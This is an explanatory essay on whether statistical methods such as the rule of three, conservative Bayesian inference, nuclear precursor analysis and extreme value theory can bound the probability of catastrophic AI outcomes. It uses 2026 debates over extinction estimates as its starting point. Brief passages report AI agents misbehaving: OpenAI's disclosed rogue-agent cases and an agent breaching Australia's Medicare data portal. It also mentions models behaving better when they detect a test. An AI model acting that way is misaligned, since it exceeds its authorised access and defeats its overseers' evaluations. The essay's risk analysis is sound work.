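# Can statistical tail estimation bound the probability of worst-case AI outcomes?

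## What it would mean to bound the probability of a worst-case AI outcome

Tail estimation uses recorded events to estimate how often far more extreme ones will happen. Dam engineers do it for floods, insurers for hurricanes, and banks for market crashes. The "tail" is the part of a probability distribution that covers outcomes far beyond the usual ones. A worst-case AI outcome is an AI-caused event at the extreme end of a stated severity scale. Depending on the scale, it may be a single dangerous chatbot answer or human extinction. A trustworthy upper bound on the probability of such an event would be much more useful than the many published guesses, because a regulator or an insurer could plan around it.

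The difference mattered in a public argument that began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), backed him, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

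Critics questioned the basis for the 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) pointed out that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasted such estimates with rain forecasts, which rely on physics and centuries of data, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rely on a hundred years of aviation records. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates it is "making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

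People also changed the number as they repeated it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) dropped the "more than" and brought the deadline forward to 2030. Shendruk's article moved the deadline too, probably by combining Hubinger's figure with Coxon's date. This is a large change, because if the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over the first four.

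### Estimates, ceilings and assumptions

An estimate is a best guess at a probability, and it may be too high or too low. An upper bound is a value that the probability does not exceed, given stated assumptions and a stated level of confidence. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" has no upper bound, so it is compatible with both 11% and 95%. Wright (2026) reports in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%, which is consistent with "more than 10%". The closest statement to an upper bound came from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Scribner quotes as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Using that remark as a bound requires an estimate of the probability of nuclear war, and the bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

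The critics' complaint applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If no data support "more than 10%", none support "less than 1%" either, so the lack of data doesn't show that the risk is low. Anyone who wants to offer reassurance needs evidence just as much as anyone who wants to raise the alarm.

Suppose that someone does this work and produces a bound. It will hold only under assumptions: that the test data resemble real use, say, or that the tail of the distribution has a certain form. Write $E$ for the bad event and $A$ for "all the assumptions are true". Then

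$$P(E) = P(E \mid A)\,P(A) + P(E \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A) \le P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a worst-case outcome has a probability of at most one in a million if certain assumptions hold, and there is a 1% chance that at least one of them is false. If we know nothing about how likely the outcome is in that case, the bound on its overall probability rises to just over 1%, ten thousand times higher. Almost all of that bound comes from doubt about the assumptions.

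The 1% in this example is also a different kind of probability from the one in a million. Probability as long-run frequency is the share of trials in which something happens: the share of flights that crash, or of chatbot responses that break a rule. Probability as degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, and one way to measure it is by the bets that the person would accept. A statistical bound in the ordinary sense concerns frequency. When a statistician reports a 95% upper bound, the 95% describes the procedure: over many repetitions, it gives a ceiling at or above the true frequency at least 95 times in 100. Extinction happens at most once, so its "frequency" exists only across imagined repetitions of history. (A statistician can also put a ceiling on a frequency by starting from a prior belief and updating it on data, but with few data the prior does most of the work.)

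Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, and everyone inside the laboratories understands it as one. Axios explained that a figure of 10% can be shorthand there for enormous uncertainty. The public interprets such figures differently because most probabilities an ordinary reader meets, such as surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure. Valentine (2026) made this observation in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, and concluded that a number from an expert implies that such a procedure exists. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin, and later admitted to having guessed, would have reason to be angry. Gold accepts that degrees of belief are useful for comparing views and for updating them on new information. However, a degree of belief does not set an upper bound on the probability of a worst-case outcome.

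### From one bad answer to extinction

Extreme outcomes differ enormously in size, and so does the evidence about them. Four thresholds make a convenient ladder: one harmful output from a model, an incident with 100,000 deaths, the death of 10% of humanity, and extinction. An exceedance curve shows how probability changes along such a ladder. Its horizontal axis is severity, $x$, and its height at each point is the exceedance probability, the probability that severity passes $x$ within a given period:

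$$S(x) = P(\text{severity} > x \text{ within the period}).$$

The curve never rises as severity increases, since any event that kills 10% of humanity also kills 100,000 people. An upper bound on the probability of reaching one threshold therefore applies to every higher threshold, as long as the period and the definition of "AI-caused" stay the same. But the lower thresholds are often too likely to be reached for this to help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on one panel gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If that forecast is right, any valid upper bound for such an event is at least 62%, which is too high to be useful as a bound on extinction.

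| Rung | Threshold | Observations behind the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful output | A response that breaks a stated rule | Millions of outputs, and more on demand |
| Large incident | 100,000 deaths | None |
| Global catastrophe | 10% of humanity, about 800 million people | None |
| Extinction | No survivors, or too few to recover | None, and nobody would be left to record one |

Nearly all the data lie at the low-severity end of the curve. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that OpenAI scanned "tens of millions" of records of its coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. The AI Incident Database covers somewhat more severe cases. It holds over 1,600 reports of alleged harm or near harm, none of them anywhere near 100,000 deaths. Shendruk describes cases ranging from a driverless car that struck a child to a deepfake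 scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The collection is patchy because it relies on people to submit incidents by hand, and only incidents that are already public.

Data on low-severity incidents do not determine the probability of high-severity ones. Suppose two curves give the same probability for an incident with 100 deaths, but the first falls by half whenever severity doubles and the second falls by half only when severity quadruples. At 800 million deaths, the second curve is almost 3,000 times higher than the first. Bounding the probability of the most severe outcomes therefore requires some reason, from outside the low-severity data, to believe in one slope rather than the other.

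### What a statistical bound requires

To bound the probability of a worst-case AI outcome statistically, we need to define the event, have observations from the process that could produce it, have that process stay stable, and know how failures depend on one another.

The September dispute lacked a clear definition of the risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asked which outcomes are *similarly* bad. Benthall found the hazard equally vague, since "AI" covers so many systems. In Newport's view, the claim really concerns a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Careful people also blur definitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios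 in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

Forecasting projects define outcomes more precisely in their own questions. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. But thresholds with similar names can differ greatly, so a bound on the probability of one event doesn't apply to another. One threshold on the institute's 2026 dashboard is 100,000 deaths *or* $220 billion in damage, which a series of cyberattacks could reach without killing anyone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, while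 the expert panel's question paired $100 billion with 50 deaths.

Even with a clear definition, we still need to decide where the observations should come from. Hubinger said that "the risk from present models is low", according to the British radio station Gaydio. He fears superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, which might arise once AI builds its own successors. On his account, tens of millions of harmless coding sessions are good evidence about coding sessions, but they come from a different process from the one that worries him. The usual remedy is to borrow frequencies from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected candidate classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI. Different ways of interpreting and combining them put the starting probability of extinction by 2070 anywhere between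 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, a range so wide that the choice of class decides the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that AI extinction has no reference class, though they accept that this is a matter of degree.

Stability, which statisticians call stationarity, is the assumption that the process producing the events stays the same over time. A century of crash records helps predict next year's crashes because next year's aircraft will be much like this year's. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database are rising, which could be due to more use, better reporting or more dangerous systems. Each explanation implies a different future rate.

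Dependence between failures also makes the probability of a worst-case outcome harder to bound. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past two safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million attempts. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together once in 1,000 attempts, and someone who doesn't know how the failures are related can't guarantee a lower rate. Copies of one AI model make the problem worse because they share the same learned parameters, and so the same flaws. A million test runs may therefore provide far less information than a million independent trials.

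### Why asteroids are easier

Asteroid impacts come close to meeting all four requirements, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor treat them as the exception among extinction risks. The event is easy to define as a body above a certain size hitting the Earth. Small and large asteroids belong to a connected population because collisions break large ones into smaller ones, which gives a physical reason to expect a regular relation between size and number. Their orbits obey known laws. One impact rarely makes another more likely, except when a single body breaks up as it approaches the Earth.

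Astronomers can also check the curve in several places. At the small end, *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) used recorded fireballs to estimate the population of objects from centimetres to metres across, and corrected for objects that observers tend to miss. The sizes follow a broken power law (straight lines that meet at a bend on logarithmic axes), which roughly matches an extrapolation from the larger asteroids.

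*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulates five million near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres for 150 years each. Three hit the Earth, a rate of four impacts per billion objects per year. Surveys have found about 46% of the real population, which the paper estimates at 22,800 objects. Multiplying the rate by this total gives $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$ impacts a year, or one in about 11,000 years.

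The numbers behind this estimate also yield an upper bound. By the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, three observed hits are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to 7.75. If the simulated asteroids resemble the real ones and the total is right, the upper bound is about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ a year, or one impact in 4,200 years. Those conditions matter even for asteroids. Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates published since 1941, which they consider broadly similar, but the highest is 50 times the lowest and exceeds this bound. They conclude that undiscovered asteroids are probably "known unknowns" on familiar kinds of orbit, with a partial exception for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers had found only two.

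Lunar craters provide a second record of how often larger asteroids hit. The population of asteroids in space implies that those a kilometre or more across should hit the Earth about once in 650,000 years. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares this rate with the Moon's impact rate, estimated from its craters, and finds a ratio of 11.8 ± 1.8. The Earth is a target about 13.4 times as large as the Moon, so the two separate lines of evidence agree within the uncertainty.

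All of this concerns collisions. Estimating deaths also requires models of dust, fire and failed harvests, and Nugent and colleagues note that there is little data to validate the models of global effects. Evacuation could also change the death toll. The asteroid curve is therefore reliable when its horizontal axis shows diameter, but much less reliable when it shows lives lost.

For AI, the only available measure of severity is lives lost, or some equivalent in damage. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that smaller, observable AI losses might help us estimate larger ones. They might, but the inference from small asteroids to large ones relies on collisional physics and the Moon's crater record, and nobody has found a comparable law that connects a deepfake scam to 100,000 deaths.

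## What a record without catastrophe can show

Nugent and colleagues could bound the rate of asteroid impacts because three of their five million simulated asteroids hit the Earth. Nobody has recorded an AI-caused event on any of the top three rungs of the severity ladder. A count of zero also gives an upper bound if we know the number of trials.

Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials fails with the same unknown probability $p$. The probability that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

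$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For other levels of confidence, we replace the 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns programs that learn by trial and error, uses 0.1 and finds that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. When $n$ is large, the 95% bound is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons in particular. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive an operation can rule out a death rate above 3% at 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower rates.

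ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the AI record is roughly four years long. If each year counts as one trial, four years without an incident that killed 100,000 people give a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$, or about 53%, on the annual probability of such an incident. The bound is this high because even if the annual probability were 50%, we would still get through four years without an incident one time in 16. Dividing the record into 1,461 days doesn't lower the bound, because the daily bound of about 0.2% compounds to the same 53% over a year.

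To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000 a year, we would need about 30,000 years like the last four.

Chatbot queries allow a much tighter bound because there are so many of them. A billion harmless answers give a bound of three in a billion per answer. But a service that handles a billion queries a day could still produce three harmful answers a day within that bound. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

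Developers' published safety tests are far smaller than this. AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still comply 0.57% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change our beliefs. Refusing all 520 prompts favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Clean results are therefore nearly worthless as evidence about rare harms, though they are good evidence about common ones. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not shift the odds between it and a rate half as high by a factor of two. These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, and that the model doesn't behave better because it has detected a test.

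### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Safety rules for civil airliners call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this standard is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a piece of software meets the standard.

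They considered an observer who has watched a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure and who brings no prior belief to the matter. For that observer, the probability that the program survives a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

So a run without failure gives only even odds of another run as long, and anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to test for a billion hours. Applied to the four years of AI without a catastrophe, the same formula gives a 50% chance of four more such years and a 4% chance of another hundred. I doubt anyone believes the 4% figure, which suggests that "no prior belief" is itself a strong assumption.

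Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for one failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts this to 114 years. They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs much less often than testers can run them. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait would be 16 days.

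Chatbots are closer to that exception than flight controls are, because a developer can run many copies at once and get through a billion prompts quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing makes testing on this scale possible, but that doubt then remains about the test set-up and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if an answer was correct. An AI developer's oracle is usually another model or a human rater. If it catches only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to the reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect. That may be quite a lot for a single harmful output, but nobody can run a billion trials of a whole society that uses AI.

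Testers fix the failures they find, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a military-style command and control system, which Littlewood and Strigini used in 1993, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. The total testing time behind those estimates rose from about 6,400 to 74,000 units, so each further gain in reliability took more testing. Frequent faults turn up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

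If a development method has worked $n$ times out of $n$, and we start out ignorant of how good it is, the probability that it works next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After a company has released ten safe models, the eleventh would have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe, even if we assume that it resembles the other ten.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, borrowed from ecology, for dealing with failures that testers haven't yet seen. Someone who catalogues animals can use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. The same reasoning applies to kinds of failure in a coding agent, which may leak a password one day and delete a database the next.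 The method gives a running upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a new kind of failure. This bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough. The rule of three lacks this property because it assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance.

I think this is a real improvement for ordinary failures. It still requires test sessions that are drawn from real use or reweighted, using known weights, to match it. It also counts kinds of failure without regard to severity, so a remaining probability of 1 in 1,000 could be the chance of misnamed files or of something that kills people.

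### What prior belief adds

A Bayesian statistician would say that we know more than the number of catastrophes so far, because engineers also know how they built the system, how they checked it and how similar systems turned out. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that when an event has not yet happened, it is better to include such knowledge openly in the calculation than to fall back on the rule of three. They add that deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire when used as inputs to a later decision.

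Few people can honestly state a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion and reports that conclusion.

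Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Suppose that we want 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver, which means at most $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile. By the usual formula this takes 275 million miles without a death. Now let $\theta$ be our confidence, before any road testing, that the car is already 100 times safer than that. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, where clean miles are least able to expose an unsafe car. After $n$ miles without a death, our confidence that the car meets the target is about

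$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

We need 69 million miles of driving if $\theta = 0.9$. If $\theta = 0.1$, we need 476 million, far more than the usual formula requires. If $\theta = 0.95$, we don't need to drive at all, because the original belief already assumes the conclusion. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the "100 times safer" goal in that belief, because the assessor gave no reason to trust a stricter one.

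The same formula shows how little four years without an AI catastrophe add to confidence. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the annual risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000. They would need about 7,500 years without a catastrophe, instead of 30,000. After four years, their guaranteed confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 has risen from 90% to 90.004%. Almost all of their confidence comes from the starting belief, which people disagree about.

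Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of failure-free trials needed to support a reliability claim, even where trials are plentiful. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a program has a 99% probability of handling all of its next 46 demands. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure to support it. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities this view gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the requirement rises to 46,861.

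*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when trials may be dependent and the prior evidence is weak, further successes eventually lower the assessor's confidence. As I understand it, this is because a program with independent runs and a small failure rate must fail sooner or later, so an endless string of successes fits better with runs that repeat one another. A program like that may have an unacceptable failure rate that the tests never reveal. A million conversations with copies of one model, on similar prompts, could have the same problem.

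Updating a system can also weaken the evidence from its record. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A of a car has driven its 69 million clean miles and that the maker then releases version B. If we are certain that B is no worse than A, it needs no further miles. It needs 19 million if we are 99% certain, and 170 million if we are 80% certain. The last figure is more than A needed, because the strong belief about A no longer applies directly to B. AI companies replace their models every few months, often with models that have new abilities (a later section covers such changes).

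*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying an aircraft type can be reasonable even though flight tests cover perhaps 1,000 of the hundreds of millions of flights it may make. At first, the regulator only needs confidence in the small fleet that will fly in the next six months. If those flights go well, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the following six months, and so on. The argument starts from a belief, based on how engineers developed the software, that it may well contain no relevant faults. It also requires the first failure to be small enough to learn from, so it works for harmful outputs but not for extinction.

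### When nobody is left to keep the record

A further problem is that we can't have a record of our own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases our estimates of how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions happen, because we base those estimates on the Earth's past, which had to be one that left observers.

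Suppose 1,000 planets each face a 50% chance of a huge catastrophe during some long era, and one in ten of the stricken planets recovers well enough to produce historians. The 500 planets that escape all have historians, and so do 50 of the 500 that are hit. Only 9% of these 550 planets have a catastrophe in their past, though the true risk was 50%. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no historian would find one in their planet's past, however high the risk.

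Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this produces a bias. The reply is easiest to follow for an event that always kills everyone. Let $p$ be its annual probability, and let the record cover $n$ years:

$$P(\text{we exist, clean record}) = P(\text{we exist}) \times P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{we exist}) = (1-p)^n \times 1.$$

The shadow argument uses only the last factor, which is 1 whatever the risk is. But our existence is also evidence, because observers are less likely to survive where catastrophes are common. Including that evidence gives $(1-p)^n$ again, the expression used in the ordinary zero-failure bound, so the two effects cancel.

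The two sides disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence when they could never have observed their nonexistence. I think they can, because of the philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

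For AI, it matters little which side is right. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, we can infer nothing about the risk of extinction from four years without it, and if Thomas is right, we can infer only that the risk is below 53% a year. An incident with 100,000 deaths would leave plenty of survivors to record it, so the anthropic shadow hardly affects estimates of that risk.

The dispute matters more for long records, and the longest useful one is the record of human survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to bound the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If that yearly chance were 1 in 14,000, we would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they treat higher rates as practically excluded. At 1 in 87,000, our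 chance of lasting this long would have been 10%, and they call the true rate "likely" to be lower. (The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 67,000 at 95% confidence.) The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, which lowers the "likely" bound to 1 in 870,000. They checked for survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to change these results much.

The bound covers natural risks that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors faced those too. It doesn't cover AI, and the three researchers say explicitly that they can give no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors didn't face. The 200,000-year record can't bound the risk from language models because they didn't exist then. The count of trials starts again with each new technology. For nuclear weapons, 81 years without extinction are consistent with an annual risk of up to 3.6%, and for present-day AI the record is only four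 years long.

### Incidents and near misses

No AI catastrophes are on record, but many smaller failures are, and perhaps these can be used as evidence instead. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

To turn 19 cases into a rate, we have to divide by the amount of activity that produced them, such as the number of agent sessions or hours of work. That number matters because 19 cases would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but very mild in ten billion. Nobody outside OpenAI has it. We could use the "tens of millions" of coding records that OpenAI scanned only if all 19 cases came from those records and the scan would have caught every similar one.

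OpenAI also chose what to publish, and a company that discloses more can look more dangerous than one that discloses nothing. The level of detail in a record matters as well as its completeness. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail either by braking a car needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. If a failure is logged without its type, an assessor has to guess which kind it was, and they show that even a cautious guess can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Many entries in AI incident collections give less detail than such a log.

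Reporting delays also leave gaps in the record. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even a careful list of incidents known to the government in August would have omitted it. When reports take months to arrive, the most recent months look safer than they were. This may be why most of OpenAI's cases date from May or June. The agents may have improved over the summer, or the later cases may not have come out yet, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

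The nuclear industry has similar worries but makes much better use of its near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyses precursors, which are events that complete part of the path to an accident. If a plant loses outside power and one of its backup generators fails to start, for example, analysts enter both failures into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. The commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The lining had not burst, but the commission's analysts put the probability of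 core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up these conditional probabilities and dividing by the total years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate. If 1,000 reactor-years produced ten precursors at 1 in 10,000 each and one at 1 in 100, the sum is 0.011, and the estimate is about one core-damage accident in 90,000 reactor-years. If there were no accidents in the same period, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 330 reactor-years. The near misses add a great deal of information, but the result is an estimate, not an upper bound, and its accuracy depends on the model of the plant.

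AI has no equivalent of that model. Nuclear analysts know how many reactors are running and how long they have run, the law requires plants to report incidents, and pumps and valves have their own failure records. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. To treat the breach as a precursor, we would have to list the remaining safeguards that would have had to fail for that agent to cause 100,000 deaths, and say how often each one fails.

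## How extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the data

Extreme value theory uses only the sizes of past events, so unlike precursor analysis, it needs no model of how a small failure could grow into a disaster. It relies on two theorems about the form that most tails take at sufficiently extreme values. The theory dates back to the 1920s, but researchers have only recently begun to connect it with AI research, according to *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de Carvalho and Richards, 2026).

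### The largest value in each year

Suppose a town has daily river levels for the past hundred years and wants to know about floods worse than any of them. The oldest method is to divide the record into blocks, usually years, and keep only the largest value in each. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published the main result about such maxima in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved it rigorously in 1943. It resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. If the maxima of longer and longer blocks settle into any stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must belong to a single family, the generalised extreme value distribution:

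$$P(\text{maximum} \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The location $\mu$ is where typical maxima lie, the scale $\sigma$ measures how widely they spread, and the shape parameter $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail falls off.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose an event exceeds size $x$ with probability $1/x$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest of $m$ such independent events stays below $mx$ with probability $(1-1/(mx))^m$, which approaches $e^{-1/x}$ as $m$ grows. This limit is the formula above with all three parameters equal to 1.

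The largest of ten yearly maxima is also the largest value of the decade, so yearly and ten-yearly maxima must follow the same kind of distribution, with only the location and scale changed. The family is special because it meets this requirement. According to *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), moving from one year to $m$ years leaves $\xi$ unchanged and multiplies the scale by $m^{\xi}$. For a hundred years, the scale stays the same if $\xi = 0$, increases tenfold if $\xi = 0.5$ and increases a hundredfold if $\xi = 1$.

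Engineers usually report the results as return levels. The 100-year return level is the value that a year's largest event has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding, and 100 years is its return period. The name is a little misleading, since the chance of exceeding that level at least once in a given century is only 63%.

Estimated return periods can also be badly wrong. In December 1999, about 911 millimetres of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan state of Vargas, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison (2020) report in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 had implied a return period of about 18 million years for that much rain. More elaborate models gave much more reasonable return periods. The daily record used for the fit began in 1961, ten years after a neighbouring weather station had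 measured 529 millimetres in one day.

The block length also affects the estimate. The theorem approximates the maxima of longer blocks better, but longer blocks leave fewer maxima to fit. Belzile and Davison's 2026 paper uses 921 daily maximum gusts from a weather station in Southern California, none above 92 miles an hour. Using one-day blocks gives an estimate of the 50-year gust far above 92 miles an hour, while longer blocks give lower estimates that roughly agree with each other.

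### Everything above a threshold

Keeping one value a year throws away a lot of data, since the second-worst flood of a bad year may exceed the worst flood of a quiet one. In the 1970s James Pickands, and separately August Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved a companion theorem that uses every value above a high threshold $u$. As the threshold rises, the amounts by which events exceed it approach a generalised Pareto distribution:

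$$\Pr(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The shape parameter is the same as for block maxima, while $\sigma$ now measures the typical size of the excess. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at $u - \sigma/\xi$, the largest possible value. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail declines exponentially. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail eventually follows a power law, in which each doubling of severity divides the probability by the same factor. That factor is 2 when $\xi = 1$ and 4 when $\xi = 0.5$.

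Raising the threshold doesn't change the law's form. If the law holds above 1,000 deaths, it also holds above 100,000 with the same $\xi$ and a larger scale. This lets a statistician fit the curve to observed events and use it to estimate the probability of events larger than any in the data.

Take a threshold of 1,000 deaths and a scale of 1,000 deaths, and ask how likely an event that has passed the threshold is to go on to kill more than 800 million people, or 10% of humanity. With $\xi = 1$,

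$$\left(1 + \frac{800{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000}{1{,}000}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{800{,}000},$$

which is about 1 in a million. The table gives the same calculation for other shapes and severities.

| Deaths exceed | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 10% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 800 million | 6 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 9 in 100,000 |

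At 2,000 deaths the three curves are almost the same. At 800 million the highest is 14 million times the lowest.

These are probabilities per event above the threshold. We multiply them by the expected number of such events per year to get annual probabilities. With one event every ten years and $\xi = 1$, the annual probability of more than 800 million deaths is about 1 in 8 million.

### How many events it takes

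The usual estimate of $\xi$ from $n$ events above the threshold has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, a formula used in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (Hoffmann and Börner, 2019). If the estimate is 1, it takes 62 events for the 95% confidence interval, $1 \pm 1.96 \times 2/\sqrt{n}$, to exclude both 0.5 and 1.5. Even then, if the true value were 1.5, we would have only an even chance of ruling out 1. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 145 events, which for AI would mean 145 separate incidents with more than 1,000 deaths each.

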